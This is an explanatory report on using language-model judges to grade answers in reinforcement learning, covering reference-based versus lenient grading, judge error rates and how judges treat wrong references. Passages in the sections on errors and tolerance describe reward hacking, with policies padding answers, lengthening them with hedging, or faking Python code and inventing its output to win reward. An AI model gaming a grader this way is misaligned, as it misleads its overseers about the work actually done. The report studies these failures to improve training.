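# Lenient and reference-free grading by AI judges, and the limit set by the judge's own competence

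## What is the expert ceiling, and what does lenient grading change?

Lenient grading is a way of scoring a language model's answers during training. Open-ended questions have no answer key that a program could check, so developers often have a second language model score the answers by comparing them with an expert's. An answer that is better than the expert's may then lose marks for being different. Developers who grade leniently tell the second model that a good answer may differ from the expert's or improve on it, or they withhold the expert's answer. It is an open question whether this lets the trained model surpass the expert or leaves it limited by what the second model can recognise.

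In this report, the policy is the model being trained. The judge is the language model that grades the policy's answers, and its grade is the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The expert's text is the reference answer, although the "expert" is often another model. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used references from GPT-4o. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used references from OpenAI's o3 and discarded those with a wrong final answer.

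### How a judge's score trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a question, the judge scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, compares answers to the same question. The policy produces a group of G answers, commonly eight, the judge gives each one a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes its advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers that score above the group's mean get a positive advantage and become more likely, while those below it become less likely.

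The policy learns only from score differences within a group of answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* that if all the answers score alike, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. They give the probability that a group of G answers includes both accepted and rejected ones as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is each answer's probability of acceptance. For eight answers, this is above 99% at p = 0.5 and about 34% at p = 0.05.

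### Where the ceiling comes from

The expert ceiling is the limit on a trained model that comes from rewarding agreement with the reference's author. Suppose the judge grades strictly, accepting an answer only if it says the same as the reference, and that each question has one right answer, which the reference gives on 90% of the questions. A policy that always repeats the reference earns the full reward and is right 90% of the time, while a policy that is always right earns only 90% of the reward. Training drives reward upwards, so it favours the first policy.

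When the reference is wrong, training can push the policy toward the expert's mistake, as the arithmetic of a single group shows. Suppose that of eight answers, three repeat the mistake, one is right and four are wrong in other ways. The three score 1 and the other five score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each answer that repeats the mistake has an advantage of roughly +1.3. The right answer gets roughly −0.8, the same as the four answers that are wrong in other ways. If all eight answers had been right, all eight would have scored 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

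The expert ceiling remains even when answers can earn partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number ρ(a, a\*) between 0 and 1. Roughly, this is the probability that the policy would write the reference a\* after reasoning of the kind that led it to its own answer a. An answer close to the reference earns partial credit. But the paper proves that ρ(a, a\*) = 1 implies a = a\*, so only the reference itself can earn full credit, and an answer that surpasses it cannot score above 1.

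A correct reference can still do harm when the question is open-ended. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a paper on research planning, gives the example of evaluating a new jailbreak attack, where researchers could reasonably choose different datasets, threat models or metrics and all produce sound plans. A judge that matches answers against one of those plans rejects the rest. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference texts. They argue that a research question has many valid plans, and that imitating one of them makes the model's output less diverse.

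The ceiling is where the reward is highest, but a trained policy may end up somewhere else. An expert's random slips have no pattern to learn, so a policy could learn to agree with the expert in general without reproducing them. The mistakes that strict grading passes on to the policy are the systematic ones.

### A ladder of instructions

A developer can give an AI judge several instructions that fall between requiring full agreement with a reference and using no reference at all. The further the instruction is from requiring exact agreement, the more the grading relies on the judge's own knowledge.

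Exact match needs no judge, because a program compares the strings. Zhang and colleagues first use it to check answers to search questions against a list of accepted answers. They use a language model only when the strings differ, to catch correct answers that are worded differently.

A more lenient judge accepts any answer that means the same as the reference. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for grading mathematics and science answers that no program can match includes the instruction "Judge correctness of the ANSWER's meaning, not its wording/format." To compare meanings, the judge must know when two formulas are equivalent, or when two chemical notations denote the same molecule, but it doesn't need to know whether the formula is true. The prompt also requires an answer to be both scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference, which is impossible when the reference is wrong.

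For longer answers, developers often break the comparison into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question that the judge marks as met or not met. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a method that rewrites questions together with their rubrics, adds the rule "Score CONCEPTS, not exact terms", so an answer that mentions the "SA/V ratio" satisfies a criterion about the surface-area-to-volume ratio. Because the criterion specifies the right concept, the judge only has to recognise it in unfamiliar words.

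*QUBRIC* distinguishes constitutive criteria from presupposing ones. A criterion is constitutive if the judge can apply it using only the criterion and the answer, for instance "the response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". It is presupposing if the judge must supply knowledge the criterion leaves out, for instance if it requires only a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a matter of degree, and the ladder runs from constitutive to presupposing.

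The grading described so far is strict, since an answer may differ from the reference only in wording. In more lenient grading, the judge still sees the reference but may accept an answer whose content differs from it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, show the judge the final answer to a physics problem and, where available, the reference reasoning, and instruct it to reward "Sound reasoning even if the path differs from the reference". The judge then has to follow a derivation that it cannot check line by line against the reference, though it still has the correct final answer. Bi and colleagues build the same tolerance into the reward formula, which gives the full reward to an answer that meets every factual criterion, whatever route its reasoning takes.

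Research plans have no final result for a grader to check. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tell their grader that the expert's solution demonstrates one possible approach and that other valid design choices are fine. The grader must therefore decide for itself whether a design choice that is not in the reference is valid.

Some grading prompts go further and allow for an answer that is better than the reference. Wang and colleagues set the standard in their prompt as quality comparable to or better than the reference answer's. In a method that Bi and colleagues use for comparison, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 by "how well it compares to the reference response", with the reference as a benchmark. This wording allows for a better answer but doesn't reserve a score for it, so if matching the reference already earns a 10, surpassing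 it earns a 10 as well.

Head-to-head comparison removes that cap. In one baseline, Huang and colleagues have the judge compare the policy's answer with GPT-4o's and base the reward on the result. *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training models for empathy, sets the reward using a model's estimate of the probability that the answer is better than a fixed reference. A copy of the reference, which would earn the maximum under exact match, should have only about an even chance of winning such a comparison, so the policy must beat the reference to score well. But the judge must now tell a better answer from one that is merely different, and must do so at a level above that of the reference's author.

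The last level is reference-free grading. In their second prompt, Yang and colleagues tell the judge, "You do NOT have access to the ground-truth answer," and direct it to consider physical laws, units, consistency and the plausibility of intermediate results. The judge must therefore rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. One measure of these is its competence, the share of the questions being graded that it would answer correctly itself. Whether a judge can grade beyond its competence is a separate and important question. The term "lenient grading" covers both reference-free grading and the tolerant levels before it.

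When a judge grades with a rubric, leniency can come from how the criteria are written. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model that drafts the rubric receives the reference as "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive", to use only as guidance. *Idea2Plan* takes from its reference plans only the high-level choices that any reasonable plan should address. A judge that never reads the reference may still enforce the views of whoever wrote it, because the criteria were based on it.

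### One question on every rung

An invented question illustrates the differences. One of eight bottles is contaminated. A test shows whether a sample contains any contaminated liquid, and a sample may mix liquid from several bottles. How can one find the contaminated bottle in as few tests as possible? The expert's reference answer is to test the bottles one at a time, which takes at most 7 tests.

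The policy produces three answers. Answer A also tests the bottles one at a time and ends with the word "seven". Answer B tests a mixture of four bottles, then a mixture of two of the four that could still be contaminated, then one of the last two, for a total of three tests. Answer C arranges the bottles in two rows of four, tests one row and one column, and states after only these two tests that the contaminated bottle is where the row and column cross.

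C is wrong. Testing one column shows only whether the bottle is in that column, and if it isn't, three columns remain. More generally, two yes-or-no results can distinguish only four cases, but there are eight bottles.

| Instruction to the judge | A (same as the reference) | B (better) | C (persuasive but wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with "7" | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Same meaning | Accept | Reject | Reject |
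| Same concepts in other words | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Valid derivations may differ | Accept | Reject, or part marks for sound reasoning | Reject, or part marks if the judge misses the flaw |
| The answer may be better than the reference | Accept | Accept if the judge can confirm the plan | Accept if the judge misses the flaw |
| No reference | Accept, perhaps with a modest mark | Accept if the judge can confirm the plan | Accept if the judge misses the flaw |

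The strict rungs reject C only because they reject every answer other than seven, so they wrongly reject B too. Once an answer may be better than the reference, C looks better than B to a judge looking for improvements, because the question asks for few tests and C uses two while B uses three. To tell them apart, the judge needs either the counting argument or a run of the grid plan on an unlucky case, and the instruction supplies neither. A judge without a reference also doesn't know that an expert thought seven tests were necessary. That belief is mistaken, but it would give a careful judge a reason to double-check an answer of two.

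### Errors, thresholds and reward hacking

A judge's false reject rate (FRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects, and its false accept rate (FAR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a is the share of the policy's answers that are right, the judge's acceptance rate is a(1 − FRR) + (1 − a)FAR. The judge–truth gap is this acceptance rate minus the true accuracy a, or (1 − a)FAR − a·FRR. To find a, researchers need a hidden check, a test of correctness that they use only for auditing and never show to the judge or turn into reward.

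Yang and colleagues report figures that can be used in this formula, although their grader is a program that tests solutions against physical laws, not a language model. The program fully rejected 4.9% of the correct solutions that it could run, and its false positives came to 15.8%. With these as the two error rates, a policy that is right half the time would have about 55% of its answers accepted, a gap of some 5 points. A policy that is right 20% of the time would have about 32% accepted, a gap of almost 12 points, because it gives the same grader more wrong answers to accept. A gap of zero does not prove that the grading is good, since the two kinds of error can cancel out.

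One solution to a gas-cycle problem had every sub-answer right but lost almost half its reward because it counted work done on the gas as positive, whereas the program treated work done by the gas as positive. A solution to a circuit problem got full marks despite a wrong formula in its last line, because the program did not check that formula.

With yes-or-no rewards, a right answer earns on average 1 − FRR − FAR more than a wrong one. As long as this difference is positive and the grader's errors are random, the errors slow learning but don't reverse it. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous because the policy can learn the pattern and exploit it to gain reward without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

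Length is the standard example. In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, the policy's research plans grew much longer. They explain that a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and that language-model judges favour long texts, so they limited the length of the final plan. In one training run in *QUBRIC*, on questions that had not been rewritten, answers grew 56% longer and the amount of hedging language more than doubled, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as padding to gain reward.

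A lenient instruction and a low acceptance threshold both lead a judge to accept more answers, but only the instruction can change how the answers rank. Suppose the judge gives each answer a score s and accepts it if s is at least a threshold t. Lowering t keeps every answer that passed before and may add others, so the false reject rate can only fall or stay the same, and the false accept rate can only rise or stay the same. A new instruction changes s itself, so it can move one answer above another. In the bottle example, a strict judge might give A a 5 and both B and C a 1, so no threshold accepts B without also accepting C. A tolerant judge that understands the problem gives B a 5 and leaves C at 1, so even the strictest threshold accepts B and rejects C.

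The two prompts by Yang and colleagues separate severity from the use of a reference. Both use the same five-point scale, with the same description of each mark, but only one gives the judge a reference. Another of their prompts tells the judge to be critical and to give top marks rarely. That instruction sets severity but doesn't specify what the judge should compare the answer with. Wang and colleagues found that severity also varies between judges, with stronger models marking more strictly on the same criteria.

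Under GRPO, a judge that adds one point to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by one point. This holds until scores reach the top of the scale. When a developer trains on raw scores, training depends on the order of the answers and the distances between them, and changing the judge's instructions can alter both.

### Two answers to the main question

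Some people expect lenient grading to remove the expert ceiling because they think a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. A judge that would never have thought of halving the bottles can still follow the plan and see that it works. Yang and colleagues write that "verifying a physical claim is often easier than deriving it." Goel and colleagues rely on a similar difference. Their grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training and is no more capable than the model it grades. Its advantage comes from a rubric, drawn from a published paper, that the policy never sees. Anyone who wants to drop the reference has to show that the judge keeps enough of this advantage without it.

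The rival answer is that a ceiling remains, but the judge now sets it instead of the expert. A judge can reward only the improvements it recognises. Beyond its competence, it may be unable to tell a real improvement from a persuasive mistake, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Yang and colleagues also give this answer some support. They argue that language-model judges mainly assess whether each step reads plausibly or is locally correct, so a tidy derivation from a false premise can still earn reward. They also argue that a written solution cannot be probed the way a physical system can, so they translate solutions into programs and run them.

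The disagreement is sharpest over a judge that could not have solved the bottle problem itself. If the judge still catches the flaw in answer C's grid plan, for example by trying a bottle in the wrong column, lenient grading lets it accept answer B's halving plan with little downside. If it finds the two plans equally convincing, lenient grading leads it to accept both, and C promises fewer tests than B.

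## What does strict grading wrongly reject, and what does tolerance let in?

Strict grading rejects correct answers that the reference doesn't cover. To count them, someone has to check the facts behind each answer, because a correct answer may not match the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check 624 short answers to factual questions this way. A judge that saw the references and gave a yes-or-no verdict made 66 errors by being too strict and 5 by being too lenient. Most of the strict errors occurred where the list of references was incomplete.

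Annotators found 26 answers to be right that reference-based labels had marked as wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

In a later sample of 998 answers, the yes-or-no judge rejected about 20% of right answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. For example, when asked for the largest city in Ohio, a system correctly answered Columbus, but the judge scored it 0. The references listed Cleveland, which is out of date. The judge's prompt included instructions to accept true alternative answers, but also to use only the evidence supplied, which was the reference list.

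*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o answered questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency, and a GPT-4o judge compared its answers with the agency's official replies. In 10.8% of all cases the judge rejected an answer that human raters accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. The raters accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge's false reject rate was 15% and its false accept rate was about 3%.

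Most of the false rejects came where the official reply was brief and the model's answer was more specific. One person asked whether any parts of an open-air vehicle ramp don't need fire detectors. The agency pointed to an exemption for places open to outside air and advised consulting the local fire station. The model listed all the exemptions in the standard, including that one. The judge rejected the list and the raters accepted it. Most of the exemptions have little to do with ramps, so a demanding reader might side with the judge. The raters also saw the official reply, so they may have failed to recognize some correct answers where the agency was wrong.

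Judges with a reference can be too lenient. In an analysis of one judge's errors, *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember what users tell them, found 21 wrong answers accepted and one correct answer rejected. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting, while language-model judges lean towards accepting. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Replacing a program with a language-model judge therefore may not reduce false rejects, and it can add many false accepts.

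### How often the reference is at fault

Strict grading can reject a right answer because the grader doesn't recognise it, because the reference is wrong, or because the question has several good answers and the reference gives only one. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists sort apparent failures on six benchmarks by cause. On three benchmarks with questions from public sources, the physicists attributed only four of 152 cases to the model and the other 148 to the grader, the question or the reference.

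Two of these benchmarks use rule-based graders, which caused most of the faults there. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference expressed the same quantity as √6P/18. The third benchmark's grader includes a language-model judge. Of that benchmark's 22 cases, 3 were grader errors and 18 were flawed questions or references. A judge that understands algebra can fix errors like the one over rope tension, but algebra doesn't help it when the answer is right and the reference is wrong.

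On a benchmark of condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions or their references and dropped one. With the same grader before and after, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61% to 87%. The gain reflects all the repairs, including clearer questions, not just corrected references. On the three public benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions where the grader had marked every one of the model's attempts wrong. Checking these questions is a good way to find false rejects, but it can't show how common they are overall or reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted.

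Other audits began with the questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Another question, on metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a solver who picks it fails. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the benchmark, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

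When a program generates the reference answers, one mistake in it can make many of them wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of tax problems for which the program left out the rule that one line of the form can't fall below zero. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Rejections can help developers find such defects. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a blinded audit of reference database queries. Experts found defects in 40 of the 73 references that an earlier check of rejected answers had flagged. They also sampled 40 questions on which the tests had never rejected an answer, and found 3 defective references. Defects like these 3 are harder to catch because there are no rejected answers to prompt a check.

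Even a correct reference can do harm on open-ended questions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares 14 small, fast models as judges. On questions with one checkable answer, a reference brought 11 of them to 90–93% accuracy. On a broader test where many questions have no such answer, 11 of the 14 judged less accurately with a reference than with a checklist.

### What false rejects do to training

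Wrongly rejecting a right answer does more harm in training than in an exam, because the policy may produce very few right answers to a hard question. The policy learns from a group of answers only if the judge accepts some and rejects others. Suppose the policy is right 10% of the time. If the judge accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing both accepted and rejected answers. If the judge rejects half of the right answers, the chance falls to 34%.

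*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a rule-based checker for mathematics rejects correct answers. Of 226,000 answers that the checker rejected, 38.5% were marked correct by both of two language models, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers. Early in training, it accepted no answers for 50% of the questions, but the policy had failed to produce a correct answer for only 35%. The policy therefore received no reward for its correct answers to about 15% of the questions.

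Their remedy was a small language model that rechecks the answers the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that training ended at an average score of 51.8 with the uncorrected checker and 54.5 with the false rejections corrected. The gain is modest, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

A policy can sometimes learn to avoid false rejects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with planted errors. When the checker rejected every right answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, so the false rejects only delayed its learning. But if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, the policy receives no useful signal there, and longer training doesn't help.

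A wrong reference is closer to this second case, since a right answer can't agree with it however it is worded. Gupta and Joshi report a study that replaced correct references with wrong answers from the model itself. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found in the literature is to check the references again.

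### The arithmetic of tolerance

Tolerance can recover these right answers, but most wrong answers also depart from the reference. In an example with invented numbers, 100 answers depart from the reference and 10 of them are right. A strict judge rejects all 100. A tolerant judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones lets in 8 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Only 31% of the answers it accepts are right, even though it is four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

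In general, let π be the share of departing answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts (1 − FRR), and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (FAR). Then

share of accepted answers that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

More than half of the answers a judge accepts are right when t/f is greater than (1 − π)/π, where t is the share of right answers it accepts, f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and π is the share of all answers that are right. If 10% of the answers are right, the judge must be more than nine times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers must then accept less than about 8.9% of the wrong ones.

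Tolerance reduces the total number of errors under the same condition. A strict judge errs by rejecting right answers, which make up a share π of all departing answers. A tolerant judge's error share is π(1 − t) + (1 − π)f, which is less than π exactly when πt is greater than (1 − π)f. In the illustration, the strict judge makes 10 errors and the tolerant judge makes 20, of which 2 are false rejects and 18 are false accepts.

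| Departing answers that are right (π) | Right among those accepted, if t = 80% and f = 20% | t/f needed for a majority to be right | Highest f allowed if t = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 19 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 31% | 9 | 8.9% |
| 30% | 63% | 2.3 | 34% |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | 80% |

Much therefore depends on π, which depends on how good the policy is compared with the expert who wrote the reference. Suppose each question has one right answer, the expert gives it 90% of the time, and the policy and expert err independently and never make the same mistake. If the policy is right 60% of the time, only 13% of its departures from the reference are right, and a tolerant judge does harm. If the policy is right 95% of the time, 66% of its departures are right, and the same judge does good. Tolerance is therefore safest once the policy has overtaken the expert, and riskiest early in training, when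 most departures are mistakes.

Measured values of π vary. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers that reference-based labels marked wrong in their later sample were right. Some of these only reworded the reference. But their breakdown of verdicts implies that roughly 28% of the answers that their own grader found not to match any reference were also right.

That grader accepts any answer that matches a reference. For other answers, it uses a note compiled from Wikipedia without access to the answer, and relies on its own knowledge if the note doesn't settle the matter. Leaving aside a deduction for factual slips, it favoured about three quarters of the right answers that differed from the references and about 6% of the wrong ones, a good ratio of about 13. More than 80% of the favoured answers that differed from the references were right.

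Even so, the grader was more lenient with wrong answers than the yes-or-no judge, raising their average score from 0.03 to 0.07. It also cut the average loss on right answers from 0.20 to 0.08. One wrong answer gave a gale as 9 on the Beaufort scale instead of the reference's 8. The note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and the grader accepted the answer.

The same arithmetic applies when a judge has a correct reference but makes mistakes comparing answers with it. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a judge with the answer key for questions about solar-cell materials rejected 16.6% of right answers and accepted 10.3% of wrong ones. Because only 20.4% of the answers were right, the wrong answers it accepted outnumbered the right ones it rejected, and it reported too high an accuracy, 25.2%. By the formula, about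 67% of the answers it passed were right.

### Why a policy can still learn from such a judge

Training does not necessarily make the policy worse when 69% of the accepted answers are wrong, because GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. In the illustration, the average reward is 0.8 for a right answer, 0.2 for a wrong one, and 0.26 over all 100 answers. In a large group, a right answer then has an average advantage of about +1.2 and a wrong one about −0.14. The 18 accepted wrong answers become more likely, but the 72 rejected ones become less likely, and on balance the policy gives fewer wrong answers.

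Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out in general. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is J/σ, where J = t − f is the difference between the two acceptance rates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If w is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, their simplified model of GRPO gives

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where the t in dw/dt stands for training time and η for the learning rate. When J is positive, w shrinks towards zero. When J is negative, w grows until wrong answers take over, and when J is zero nothing systematic happens. A noisy judge with a positive J delays learning but leads to the same end. Learning is also slow when right answers are rare, since the factor w²(1 − w)² is almost eight times smaller at w = 0.9 than at w = 0.5. If the policy never produces a right answer, it can't learn at all.

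Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards in experiments with a model that writes Python code, and accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J, as predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance of random errors, using a single random seed. The best unit-test score was about 0.89 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.90 with 30% false rejects and 5% false accepts. It fell to 0.78 when both rates reached 50%, where J is zero.

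The theory is too optimistic in some cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. They also report that false accepts do more harm than false rejects at the same J. With J at 0.3, a code-writing model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. This is a reason for developers to prefer a slightly too strict judge to a slightly too tolerant one.

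J can also be positive on average but negative on particular questions. In the earlier example, where the reference is wrong, a strict judge rejects the one right answer and accepts three of the seven wrong ones, so J is −0.43. A tolerant judge that recognises the right answer could make J positive.

Tolerance can also make J negative for some kinds of wrong answer. The theory assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Suppose instead that 18 of the 90 wrong answers in the illustration are persuasive and the judge always accepts them, but it always rejects the other 72. The judge still accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones overall, so the overall J is still 0.6. But the persuasive wrong answers have an average advantage of +1.7, more than the right answers' +1.2, while the other wrong answers have −0.6.

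At first, right answers and persuasive wrong ones both replace the plain mistakes, so accuracy rises. Once the plain mistakes are gone, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 100% of the remaining wrong ones. J is now −0.2, and further training replaces the right answers with persuasive wrong ones. The judge is the same throughout, but its false accept rate rose because the policy changed the mix of answers it grades.

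Egashira and colleagues produced this kind of failure on purpose. In one experiment, their checker accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code and to invent the output. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the rewarded pattern before training, and on whether that pattern appeared with right or wrong answers.

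Another of their checkers accepted any number close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and progress stalled. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay on only one side of the right number. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet it trained a worse model, probably because it pushed the answers consistently too high or too low. A low false accept rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

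Such patterns also occur by accident. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a mathematics checker that allows a fixed relative error, so it accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. It accepts a count of 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, but rejects 101 when the correct answer is 100.

But training does not always increase the share of wrong answers that a lenient grader accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training on real programming tests that were too easy to pass but still accepted right programs more often than wrong ones. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow. Those tests check what a program does when it runs. A judge that reads an answer can also be swayed by how it is written. Training against a judge can therefore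 raise its false accept rate, because a policy can change how it writes without getting more questions right.

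## Do judges follow the instruction they are given about the reference?

Strict and tolerant grading are instructions to the judge, and they produce different rewards only if the judge follows them. Ordinary grading rarely shows whether it does, because when the reference is correct and the judge knows the subject, it reaches the same verdict whether it relies on the reference or on its own knowledge. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive judges mark answers to Taiwanese exam questions against the official scoring standard. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and six frontier judges gave almost the same marks. Researchers give judges deliberately wrong references to see what they do when the reference contradicts their own knowledge.

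### Wrong references for familiar facts

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones in four sets of factual questions. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the correct reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced Buffon with Joyce John II, a non-footballer whose name came from elsewhere in the same dataset. A plausible swap replaced him with the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, a wrong answer invented by GPT-5. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

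Each question had one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the wrong reference. Thirteen judges graded both answers against both references. The prompt, a widely used template from OpenAI, included the instruction to grade against a "gold target". When given the wrong reference, a judge that follows this instruction should therefore fail the right answer and pass the wrong one.

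On SciQ, a set of science questions, every judge was more than 90% accurate with the original references in the random-swap test. With the swapped references, accuracy fell by 2 points for GPT-5 and by 60 for Llama-3.3-70B, with the other judges in between. Plausible swaps did less damage, from 1 point for GPT-5 to 22 for GPT-4o. The results for random swaps on SciQ show that judges disobey in different ways:

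| Judge, given a wrong reference | Right answers marked incorrect | Wrong answers that match the reference marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the reference (ideal) | 100% | 100% |
| Follows only its own belief (ideal) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23% | 47% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 24% | 93% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on their own knowledge and disregard the reference. That is only half true of GPT-4o. If it had simply followed its own knowledge, it would have passed the right answers, but it failed most of them too. In effect, it passed an answer only if the answer agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. The small thinking version of Qwen-3 came closer to the opposite rule, under which agreement with either is enough. (The prompt also offered the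 grade "not attempted", so an answer that escaped "incorrect" did not necessarily pass.)

The paper also reports that larger models were not consistently better at following the instruction. But GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, so judges don't inevitably disregard it.

GPT-4o applied a similar double test in a more ordinary case, described in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes". The graded answer agreed, but repeated advice from a doctored passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o's task was only to check agreement with the reference, but it marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, as a human might well have done.

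### Prompts that did not restore obedience

Lee and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o follow its instructions about the reference more closely by changing the prompt. With the standard prompt, randomly swapping references on SciQ lowered its accuracy by 49 points. Explicitly telling it to use only the given reference and no outside knowledge reduced the loss to 34 points. Adding worked examples that included swapped references left the loss at 49 points, and asking the judge to reason step by step increased it to 66.

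With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning helped instead, reducing the loss from 22 points to 18, and to 12 with a majority vote over several attempts.

They also read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into an incorrect one. In every case the judge had overridden the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped-in reference was Bing Russell. The judge wrote that this was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it failed the answer that matched the reference. The judge did not follow its instruction, but a careful human grader would also suspect a clerical error in the reference.

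### False solutions to physics questions

A wrong number in a physics solution is harder to notice. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five judges mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The judges marked each answer without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. A language model made the false solutions by mechanically changing the official answer, for instance by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or shifting it by a factor of ten.

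The error in the table is the average difference between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the answers matches the human ranking, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: true solution | Error: false solution | Rank correlation: none / true / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
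| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.82 / 0.89 / 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.72 / 0.82 / 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.62 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.77 |

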